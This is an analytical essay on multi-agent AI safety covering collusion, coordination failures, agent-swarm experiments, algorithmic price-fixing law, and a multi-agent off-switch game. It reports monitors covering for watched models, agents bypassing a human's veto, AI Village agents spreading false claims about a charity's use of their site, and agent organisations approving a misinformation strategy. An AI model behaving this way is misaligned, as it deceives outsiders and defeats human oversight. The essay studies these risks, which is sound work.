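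Aligned AI advisers also can't help with coordination problems that arise before they exist. In a December 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Christiano said that people may have no good way to opt out of delegating work to AI, and that this "might be a very hard coordination problem". People would face that problem while their AI systems were still unaligned. This fits his preference for work on human institutions, but it also means that some coordination work can't wait for alignment.

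### Where Ngo's eight claims fit

Richard Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* separates eight easily confused arguments, four about training AGIs and four about what happens once they are in use.

| Claim | Main reason given |
|---|---|
| 1. Training agents together is a likely way to build AGI | Competition and cooperation shaped human intelligence |
| 2. It is also one of the most dangerous ways | Competition may have made humans deceptive and hungry for power |
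| 3. Standard safety techniques won't work there | Agents learn skills and motives that their rewards don't directly specify |
| 4. It makes new safety techniques possible | Agents might learn the norms of a group |
| 5. The first AGIs will enter a world with many AIs nearly as good | A slightly worse system is easier to build |
| 6. AGIs will work in collectives | Owners gain by copying a system and letting the copies share knowledge |
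| 7. Poor coordination between AGIs is a major existential risk | Systems that each serve their users may still interact badly |
| 8. Conflict between AGIs could cause suffering on a large scale | Agents may make extreme threats and carry them out |

Ngo thought that all eight claims deserved further investigation, but he didn't believe all of them as stated. He singled out claim 7 because he had seen little compelling explanation of why interactions between many aligned AIs might be catastrophic. Christiano made a similar complaint about Critch's story. Both want to know which decisions would lead to the owners' ruin if the agents serve their owners.

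Ngo accepted that AGIs will probably work in collectives. He compared them with humans, who overtook chimpanzees because millions of people accumulated culture together, not because any one person was clever enough to take over the world.

One commenter argued that all four claims about deployment give people in AI governance a reason to care about multiple systems, but don't require technical alignment research to look beyond a single one. By alignment, the commenter meant ensuring that your AI isn't working against you. The commenter added that if biological weapons turned out to be more dangerous than AI, more people should work on biosecurity, but alignment research would stay the same. Ngo replied that you might be confident about one system but not that 1,000 copies of it working together wouldn't turn against you.

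That reply supports testing copies in groups, but Ngo also wrote that he didn't yet think the prospect of collectives should significantly change alignment research. His essay gives some support to making single systems safe first, mainly through his doubts about claim 7, though he didn't dismiss collectives as a subject.

### Whether collusion needs willing members

Harmful collusion requires agents that are willing to do harm. If an agent that reviews code refuses to pass bad work, the agent that writes the code can't recruit it, however well the two communicate. Developers who remove that willingness therefore don't have to anticipate every covert signal or private channel that agents might use.

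Even a partial improvement in the safety of single agents could greatly reduce the risk of collusion. Suppose that a swarm has 1,000 agents, that each has an independent 0.1% chance of being willing to collude, and that two willing agents are enough to cause harm. The chance that the swarm contains at least two is about 26%. If better training cuts the individual rate tenfold, to 0.01%, that chance falls more than fiftyfold, to about 0.5%.

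But the calculation only holds if agents fail independently, and copies of one model tend to fail together. A flaw that appears in only one situation in a thousand could affect the whole swarm at once. If that situation is the presence of other copies, testing one agent alone will miss the flaw, which was the point of Ngo's example.

Agents can do harm together even when none of them is willing to harm anyone. The shop software described earlier, which answers each price cut with one of its own, may keep prices high because this earns its owner more. The agents that carried out parts of a spying campaign for hackers each received a task that looked harmless. Removing malice from these agents wouldn't have changed what they did.

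Whether an agent that overcharges buyers is badly aligned depends on whose wishes count. By the definition that Ngo's commenter used, the shop's agent is aligned, because it doesn't work against its owner. For the willingness argument to hold, developers would have to make agents care about outsiders as well. The agents would also have to recognise the harm, and an agent that sees only its own shop's sales may not be able to.

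The argument is strongest for collusion against developers, such as a monitor covering for the model it is supposed to watch. A monitor reliably disposed to report its findings would have no reason to take part. These cases are among the most worrying, and training the individual agent seems the right place to start on them, provided that developers also test it alongside other agents.

### Unaligned agents in any arrangement

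Suppose a dozen powerful AI systems each try to produce as much as possible in a different industry. They are so evenly matched that none can defeat the others, and they negotiate well enough to avoid war. People would still be in trouble, because leaving them land or energy would serve none of the systems' goals. Good coordination might even make things worse, since the systems could divide the world between them without wasting resources on fighting.

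Alignment comes first in the sense that coordination helps agents get more of what they want, so it matters a great deal what they want. A commenter on *Utopia in the Fog* wrote that whatever the scale of the system, "you want it to be doing what you want it to be doing". The essay itself accepts that alignment would help people build the right agents for a world with many of them.

But the claim that no arrangement of unaligned agents is safe is too strong if it covers weak agents. Banks employ people they don't fully trust, and divide duties among them so that no single employee can steal much. In the same discussion, another participant argued that if no AI quickly gains a decisive advantage, developers can build many agents and weed out the bad ones. Arrangements like these could keep moderately capable systems safe for a time, even if they would fail against systems much more capable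 than their overseers.

Safeguards that rely on AI agents to check one another fail if the agents collude, just as a bank's safeguards fail when the cashier and the auditor split the money. Developers will have to rely on unaligned systems to check one another until alignment is solved, and the longer that takes, the more it will matter whether those systems secretly cooperate. So although alignment comes first logically, collusion may be the more pressing problem in the meantime.

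### Coordination without alignment

Supporters of multi-agent research might hope to make progress on alignment along the way. The essay *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues against one version of this hope, that an AGI would have to solve alignment to make full use of other agents. It names two core problems of alignment: shaping what a new mind ends up wanting, and overseeing a mind more capable than yourself. It argues that an AGI could gain nearly all the benefits of coordination without solving either.

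An AI that delegates tasks to copies of itself doesn't need to build new AIs, and no copy is much more capable than it is. The copies may behave differently because their instructions differ, but the coordinating AI can handle this with ordinary oversight. AIs from different makers can't rely on a shared design, but they could use tools that people lack, such as cryptographic proof of what code another agent is running or complete records of what it did and thought. They could also put up a deposit that they lose if they cheat. With these tools, two agents can do business without knowing how the other acquired its goals.

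The exception is an AI that builds a successor more capable than itself, which puts it in the same position as human developers today. Even then, it would need to solve alignment only if it had stable goals that it wanted the successor to share. A system that simply follows instructions might build the successor without caring what goals the successor has.

The essay is convincing on this point, but it leaves open how much priority coordination work deserves, and it can even support a separate programme. If coordination is mostly a matter of incentives, verification and security, as the essay argues, then researchers who study how goals form in a single mind won't necessarily learn how to prevent a price war or detect a cartel. Tools that help AIs trust each other won't necessarily help the people around them either, because colluders can also use proofs and deposits.

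### First in logic and first in the budget

Alignment may be a prerequisite for preventing collusion and coordination failure, but that doesn't mean it should get most of next year's funding. A car without brakes is dangerous on any road, yet governments wrote traffic laws before brakes were perfect. The division of resources should depend on how much an extra researcher would achieve in each field.

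Let *a* be the probability that developers align their systems, and let *c* be the probability that aligned systems then coordinate well enough to avoid disaster. The chance of a good outcome is *a* × *c*. If *a* is zero, work on coordination achieves nothing, which is what the argument from logical order gets right. If *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9, raising *a* by 0.05 improves the chance of a good outcome by 0.045, while raising *c* by 0.05 improves it by only 0.025. But if many people already work on alignment, the effort that would raise *c* by 0.05 might raise *a* by only 0.02. The gain from alignment is then 0.018, and coordination is the better investment although it is the smaller problem. (The numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the possibility that better coordination gives developers more time to work on alignment.)

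Critch and Christiano disagreed mainly about these quantities. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on alignment anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. He didn't want existing alignment researchers to switch, but he thought a newcomer would do more good by working on how systems with different owners bargain and cooperate. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own story the companies try to do this and fail. He still considered single-system alignment the easiest place to make progress.

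They also judged the risks differently, though neither derived his view from data. Critch put at least a 10% chance on human extinction this century through two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single AI. Shulman thought that aligning single systems reasonably well would remove most of the risk.

Christiano had described society-wide failures himself. *What failure looks like* presents them as what follows "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and he considered his *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) similar in many ways to Critch's story. One reader who compared the two 2021 stories thought that fixing either alignment or coordination would make both much less plausible. This reader guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment, but that each person's interest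 in the two subjects mattered more than this difference. Such a small preference wouldn't justify leaving coordination without its own tests or staff.

### What would count against the view

Supporters could make the view untestable by calling every agent that takes part in a harmful outcome misaligned. To make it testable, they would have to specify in advance how a safe agent behaves, including how it treats people other than its owner. Researchers could then test agents individually for that behavior and measure the interaction effect among those that pass. A large effect would count against the view if it was no smaller among models with better individual scores. If the effect shrank as those scores rose, that would support making single systems safe first.

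Christiano's claim about human coordination needs a different test. Researchers could give pairs of people and pairs of agents the same disputes, with the same access to contracts and mediators. Relying on human institutions would be a mistake if agents that served their owners well still reached much worse settlements than people did, or if the mediators couldn't keep up with the agents. A detailed case, even a hypothetical one, would also help. Christiano asked Critch to explain the decisions that an aligned chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting humanity. Setting out those decisions one by one, and showing that each served the owners' real interests as far as the executive could tell, would answer both Christiano's objection and Ngo's doubt.

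## The case that the concern is premature

Someone can accept that individually safe agents might do harm together and still think it is too early to rank that risk with single-system safety. Today's agents may be too clumsy to be very dangerous as a group. Courts and regulators already deal with price-fixing, the most familiar kind of collusion. Researchers may also learn little about later agents from tests built around today's.

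Much of this case comes from economists and competition lawyers writing about pricing software. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024), in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked at the algorithms that firms commonly use and concluded that fears of collusion "may be overblown". They argue that better demand forecasts may even undermine collusion. A cartel member gains most by undercutting when demand is high, so a firm that can predict a busy month has more reason to cheat in it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analysed a learning algorithm that earlier researchers had reported to collude, and found "no immediate reason for alarm". They also cite sceptics who go further and call such collusion science fiction. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, consider the threat real but complain of "woefully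 little empirical research" on how pricing algorithms behave.

These doubts may not apply to all AI agents. A price cartel is hard to sustain because each member has to resist the temptation to cheat month after month, whereas an agent that reviews another agent's code may need to collude only once, by not reporting a problem.

### How badly today's agents work together

If agents can't manage a shared project that their owner wants them to finish, they seem unlikely to manage a conspiracy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) includes two experiments that measured how well agents manage shared projects.

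In one experiment, Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. The swarms worked for 12 hours. Anthropic told some simply to form teams, gave others a list of roles such as artistic direction and play testing, and put others under an agent acting as chief executive. These differences in instructions had little effect. The games were consistently bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

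The researchers measured the fraction of pull requests merged by the end and how much code the agents shared. A pull request is an agent's proposed change to shared code, which the group can merge into the main version or leave to lapse. To score an agent's code sharing, the researchers took the fraction of each of its files that other agents wrote and averaged these fractions, weighting each file by the fraction the agent wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another would score (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.23.

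| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Few, and a steeply falling fraction as swarms grew | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.6 | Few, and a steeply falling fraction as swarms grew | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 | Most | Very little |
| Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
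| Sonnet 5 | Most | Higher than in other models with a high merge rate |

In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they abandoned many of them after their changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked together and still had a high merge rate. The merge figures are better evidence about coordination than the poor quality of the games, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' poor taste. The experiment compared swarms only with other swarms, so it can't show whether a single agent would have built a better game.

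In the other experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The swarm, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Independent agents on the same model found 21 while processing 6.5 million.

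The swarm's apparent advantage, which is large even allowing for its longer run, seems partly due to where the agents searched. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the swarm's flaws lay elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. If exactly half of the swarm's flaws were in those directories, it used around 200,000 tokens for each, against around 310,000 for the independent agents, so the swarm may have been somewhat more efficient. But one side had only 21 findings, so chance could explain much of that gap. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, which suggests that using both would be worthwhile.

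The agents did better at the bug hunt than at the game because they didn't depend on one another. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can keep searching, whereas one bad change to a shared program can break everyone's work. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that agents currently gain little from close coordination. But an attacker who wants to break into many systems faces a task much more like the bug hunt. Collusion on prices may need even less coordination, and agents in Anthropic's simulated market colluded easily.

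### A village of confused agents

The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, shows what happens when agents work together for much longer. It began with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 agents, from several developers, running eight hours a day. They share a group chat, email and documents, and pursue goals that last one to three weeks, such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following the project as an outside observer.

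Many of the agents' problems start with memory. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to record in a memory file, which it condenses when the file gets too long. The file tends to keep the agent's conclusions without its doubts. The agents write histories, guides and lists of lessons to make up for this, but they seldom reread them.

The agents also struggle to limit the scope of a plan. When the organisers gave them a way to ask humans to do tasks in the physical world, one agent proposed an artwork visible from a satellite and another suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the group had added time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and an event spanning 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the previous one, but the project collapsed. Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents expanded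 a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

False beliefs spread through the group as well. In a game with secret saboteurs, one agent admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur and then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records. On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist and took it as gaslighting when humans told them so.

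The agents' confusion also led them to give outsiders false information. They built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, sent a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents recorded it as evidence that the site was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

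These are field observations with no comparison group of agents working alone, so they don't show how much of the trouble came from interaction. A single agent with a poor memory could also have turned a rejection into an endorsement. Kozobarich expects better models to fix some of the most basic failures, but she thinks groups of agents will still need ways to decide what counts as reliable evidence and to keep treating human input as authoritative.

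Agents' clumsiness makes successful collusion less likely, but it also causes miscoordination. So if the Village is evidence that collusion is a distant problem, it is also evidence that miscoordination is already a problem. Sceptics can reply that an unplayable game does little harm, and that companies will fix such failures because they want agents that work. This seems right for most of what happened in the Village. But companies that teach agents to work together well will also give them much of what they need to collude.

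Sonnet 5's results suggest that this may already be happening, although they come from one model on one kind of task. Anthropic doesn't expect greater intelligence, or aligning each agent, to produce good coordination automatically. Its researchers write of the failures in their experiments that "nothing suggests they will fix themselves". If they are right, clumsiness could keep doing damage in some cases for some time, and nobody can count on it to keep protecting people in others.

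### What competition law covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, applies only to agreements. Rivals can agree without meeting, as in a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, where they coordinate through a third party such as a company that sells them all pricing software. But if two filling stations watch each other's signs and each decides independently to keep its price high, neither breaks the law. As Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains, a plaintiff who can show only similar prices also needs "plus factors", meaning evidence that the firms coordinated rather than deciding separately.

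In *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (2026), Christopher Gardner and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, say they believe existing antitrust law is adequate. They compare two sets of lawsuits. In Las Vegas, courts rejected claims against hotels that used Rainmaker, a pricing tool that by their account relied on public data there. RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, had used confidential data from its customers and had to accept restrictions. Gardner and Londoño infer that judges and prosecutors can already tell a useful tool from a cartel. The law is still changing, however. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court has since revived claims over shared pricing software, emphasizing allegations about nonpublic data.

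The RealPage litigation is the best test so far of the view that the concern is premature. Under its deal with the Justice Department, the company may train its software only on nonpublic data that is at least a year old (The Independent, *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, and it maintains that its use of nonpublic data led to lower rents. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

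Separately, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay renters $359.9 million, also without admitting liability. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 and that the renters' claims against RealPage itself continue. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. Several states are still suing. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal resolves their claims.

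So the law can deal with software that pools rivals' secrets, and the sums are large enough to deter other firms. But the RealPage cases have mostly ended in settlements, which bind only the parties and create no precedent, as Gardner and Londoño acknowledge. All the cases also involve human landlords or hoteliers who chose to use a common service, not agents that learned to keep prices high by watching one another.

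The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, goes a little further. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

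It is uncertain how much California's statute changes. A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that some lawyers see the ban on agreements as mostly a restatement of existing law, and that most California courts already applied the easier standard for complaints. The ban on coercion is new, but the statute doesn't define coercion. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) cites a legislative committee that described it as imposing "negative consequences" on someone who doesn't accept the price.

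A federal lawsuit that three drivers filed in June 2026 is an early test. They accuse about a dozen companies, including Walmart and 7-Eleven, of using software from a firm called Kalibrate to keep fuel prices high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says* (2026). The drivers say the software encourages filling stations to upload private price data and then recommends prices. Kalibrate denies the claims.

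### Collusion without an agreement

The two shops described earlier, whose software answers every price cut with another until the rival gives up, could charge cartel prices without anyone having done anything illegal. If each shop has written its own program, California's definition of a common pricing algorithm doesn't apply, because the shops don't share one. If both rent the same general-purpose AI model and let it read the other's prices, the model might well meet the definition. Even then, the shops would break the new law only if they had an agreement or somebody coerced somebody else.

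Ezrachi and Stucke (2020), in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, warn that collusion of this kind may go undetected and unchallenged. Gardner and Londoño reply that tacit collusion and the reasons for it are centuries old, and that the best protection is to let new competitors into the market. That should help where entry is easy, but it is less useful to tenants in Gardner and Londoño's own example of a market with too little competition, a city where zoning rules keep new landlords out.

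Some states have tried to write broader rules, but these are hard to draft. New York made it illegal for landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement of that provision against landlords (Lowenstein Sandler, *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law*, 2026). The judge thought it probably restricted protected speech too broadly, since it would cover a consultant who ran public rental data through software and offered advice. The state has asked the court to reconsider. From July 2027, New Jersey will instead prohibit companies that coordinate landlords from facilitating parallel pricing among them. This comes closer to covering tacit collusion, but only for rents and only where such a company exists.

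Price-fixing is also the form of collusion that institutions are best prepared to handle. An agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it usually belong to the same company, so competition law offers no remedy if the reviewer covers for the writer. The argument that existing institutions will cope is therefore good for cartels that share software, weaker for tacit collusion, and nearly irrelevant to the collusion that safety researchers fear most.

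### Whether today's methods will carry over

A sceptic who accepts all of this can still object that the agents will change before the tests are ready. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, a test designed around Opus 4.6 would have checked for abandoned pull requests. With Opus 4.8, most of those were gone, and the main problem was that agents avoided one another. Sonnet 5 had neither problem to the same degree. Similarly, Akbir Khan's worry about private codes became less pressing once most agents wrote to each other in ordinary language.

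The research on pricing algorithms gives more support. Much of it uses Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a score for each price in each situation and updates only the score of the price it has just charged. Den Boer and colleagues discuss work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which prices became competitive once the algorithm also took account of what the other prices would have earned. Den Boer and colleagues take this as a sign of how sensitive high prices are to "just a little more intelligence". They also cite a study in which collusion that algorithms had learned in training broke down in the market itself.

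Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, makes the related complaint that researchers who find collusion often use market simulations so simple that basic algorithms can cope with them, and that these algorithms avoid many of the problems machine-learning engineers face in practice. Some sceptics go further and predict that the problem will disappear. They argue that algorithms charge too much because they have failed to learn how to compete, and that better ones will learn. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019) sets out this view to answer it.

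But if results from one kind of agent don't carry over to another, that applies to reassuring results too. The weaknesses of Q-learning were never good evidence about agents built on language models, which can reason about a rival's likely response before they meet it. In Anthropic's pricing game, such agents colluded even without a private channel, although they are far more sophisticated than Q-learning's table of scores. This is evidence against the prediction that more intelligent agents would collude less, at least until researchers have tested them in more realistic markets.

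Den Boer and colleagues think it should "certainly be possible" to construct an algorithm that performs well and learns to collude, and they approve of competition authorities spending resources on understanding the threat. But they object to the quality of the evidence, and they propose minimum requirements that future claims of algorithmic collusion should meet.

Other work on groups of agents should also stay useful as models change. Testers will want to compare interacting agents with isolated ones whatever model they run on. The incentive to undercut a rival depends on the payoffs, which don't change when a developer releases a new model. But a catalogue of the phrases today's agents use when they collude could be out of date within a year. Single-system tests also go out of date, and developers respond by writing new ones. The argument from transfer is a good reason to avoid tests that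 depend on one model's quirks, but it is little help in deciding how much testing to do.

### How long it takes to get ready

Waiting makes sense if people can put safeguards in place quickly once the danger is clear. The RealPage case suggests how slow this can be. ProPublica published its investigation of the company in 2022. The US Department of Justice's list of filings in *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* dates the federal complaint to August 2024 and the proposed settlement to November 2025. The judge approved the settlement in May 2026, about four years after the ProPublica investigation, and renters are claiming for rents they paid as far back as October 2018. Monterose (2026) reports in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* that the judge in the District of Columbia's own case has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date.

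The RealPage case was fairly easy to investigate because RealPage was a known company with human customers, and its software used data that those customers had supplied. Investigators would have much less evidence in a case involving agents that had never exchanged a message.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new safeguard takes four years to set up, and that there is a one in four chance of serious harm from groups of agents within that time. Someone who waits for clear proof before starting accepts a one in four chance of facing the harm without the safeguard. If the safeguard takes only three months, waiting is much less risky because there is less time for the harm to occur first. But if half of the early work is obsolete by the time anyone needs it, each useful piece will have taken twice the effort. How soon to start therefore depends on how long a safeguard takes to build and how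 long it stays useful, as well as on how dangerous agents are today.

On that reasoning, the sceptics have a good case against elaborate tests for the habits of particular models, which researchers can build fairly fast and will soon have to replace. Their case is weakest against laws, methods of comparing groups with isolated agents, and the records investigators would need after an incident, because these take longer to establish and should stay useful for longer. Even after a statute takes effect, judges must interpret it before it is ready to use. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* points out that California's courts will still have to work out what "coerces" means.

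## Whether safe agents can make an unsafe group

The three positions disagree first about whether safety composes, as computer scientists put it, meaning that a group has it whenever every member does.

Agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe as a group. Suppose three agents order blood for three hospital wards from one shared reserve of 100 units. A tester runs each agent alone and passes it if it never draws more than 40 units, which would leave at least 60 for emergencies. All three pass. On a busy night, the first two agents draw 40 units each and the third takes the remaining 20, so the reserve is empty although no agent has exceeded its limit.

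A limit of 30 units per agent would leave 10 units when three agents draw on the reserve, but a fourth agent would empty it again. No individual limit is safe unless somebody also controls the number of agents. A lock on the reserve that blocks any withdrawal leaving fewer than 20 units would work for any number of agents, without retraining them.

### Which properties survive

Some properties of individual agents carry over to the group. If no agent ever deletes a patient's record, the group never deletes one, because only an agent can delete one. The same is true of any harm that consists of one agent's act, as long as each agent avoids that act whatever the others do. An agent that leaves records alone when tested by itself might still delete one when another agent asks it to, so even for these harms, testing agents individually isn't quite enough.

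Safe agents often make an unsafe group when the harm depends on a total, as in the blood example, or on a combination. Suppose one agent can read patients' records but can't send anything outside the hospital, while another can send email but can't open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but they can do it together if the first can write to the second. So a group may be able to do something even if tests show that none of its members can. People can also exploit this by splitting harmful work into parts that each look harmless.

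*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adds that bad behaviour by individual agents doesn't always produce a bad result either, so we have to judge effects across the whole system.

Few people deny that safe agents can form an unsafe group in cases like these. The disagreement is about whether this happens with the safety properties that matter most in advanced AI, and how often.

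### Two agents and one off switch

One of those properties is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an agent that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or veto its action. The agent wants what the human wants but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The human will veto the action whenever it would do harm, so the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer.

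Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether this reasoning survives the arrival of a second agent. In their model the human sometimes makes mistakes, and approves an action worth *u* with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1). A larger β means more mistakes. When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an action that costs 1 about 27% of the time. If the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

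|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent that is unsure enough will defer to the human. It stops deferring if it becomes confident or thinks the human makes too many mistakes.

In the two-agent version, each agent controls one action. The agents choose simultaneously, without communicating, and answer to the same human. They receive the same payoff but may expect different payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when the other agent is off.

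Their test for the group uses a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and if, in any other equilibrium, each agent would be at least as happy to wait.

The main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns. Agent A controls one and agent B the other. A marketing manager can veto either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so their combined value is 0.4 times the value of A's campaign plus 0.6 times the value of B's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and β is 1. The table shows A's expectation first, then B's.

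| | B launches | B waits | B scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B scraps its campaign, A would rather wait (0.49) than launch (0.48), and the same is true of B if A scraps its own. Each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. But if B waits, A does slightly better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). Once A launches, B prefers to launch too (0.10 rather than 0.03), and A still does better by launching (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18). In the only equilibrium, both agents launch and bypass the manager. Waiting is risky for each agent because the manager may mistakenly run only the other's campaign.

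The proof depends on how much an agent's action adds when the other agent also acts. This is the value of both actions together minus the value of the other agent's action alone. The agent is willing to wait if this difference passes the same test as before. When the two values add up, the difference equals the value of the agent's own action. An agent that would wait alone will then also wait alongside others, so corrigibility composes for any number of agents.

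The values in the advertising example are not additive. With B's campaign running, A's contribution has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. Its σ² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so A will defer only if the expected value is at most 0.16. Sharing the budget has reduced A's uncertainty far more than its expected gain, so A no longer defers.

This proves that corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The agents in the example were barely corrigible, since each on its own preferred waiting by only about 0.01. The manager also made many mistakes. In this model, a manager who made none would remove the problem whatever the agents believed, because waiting would always turn out at least as well as launching or scrapping.

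Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining payoffs, so it isn't limited to shared budgets. They also note that the agents in their model can't talk, take turns or learn from each other's behaviour. Any of these could make the problem better or worse.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example that doesn't depend on a careless manager. Two countries' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each country gets a payoff of 6. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both act, each country gets 3. Each system would wait if the other were off. Together they have two equilibria: both wait, or both act. By definition, the second equilibrium is enough to make the pair incorrigible.

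This is much like the two cars that had to clear a path for an ambulance. Neither country gains by breaking a promise to wait, so a trusted hotline between the governments might solve the problem.

Designers may also be able to avoid the failure by choosing what the agents believe. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop made agents uncertain about which game they were playing and gave them particular beliefs about how rational the human was. This made the agents corrigible in some special cases. That is compatible with the negative result, which rules out only a general guarantee.

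### Organisations that behave worse than their members

Language models don't choose actions by solving for equilibria, so it takes experiments to find out whether real agents behave worse in groups. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations, by which they mean groups of agents with different roles and a common goal. Both ran on the same model.

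In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client who wanted, for example, to increase a bank's profits or sell more painkillers. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases where American federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two tasks involved writing software for a news service, which could get more views by recommending misinformation, and for a hospital, which could save money by treating fewer patients for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

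With Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals for ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. To check the grader, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader gave single agents an average of 0.85 and organisations 0.42. The people gave them 0.72 and 0.38, so the gap was smaller but still large.

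Refusals account for some of the gap, because an agent that refuses to write a harmful proposal gets a high ethics score. When one member of an organisation refused, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. But about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals.

The transcripts suggest that agents lost sight of ethics when they divided the work. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics explicitly. In an organisation, agents with broad roles raised concerns by email, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, ignored these emails, carried on with their work, and then left the senders out of later emails.

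Reviewers in the software teams didn't help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced ranking method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the difference. Neither adding simple reviews nor changing the organisation's size or structure closed the gap.

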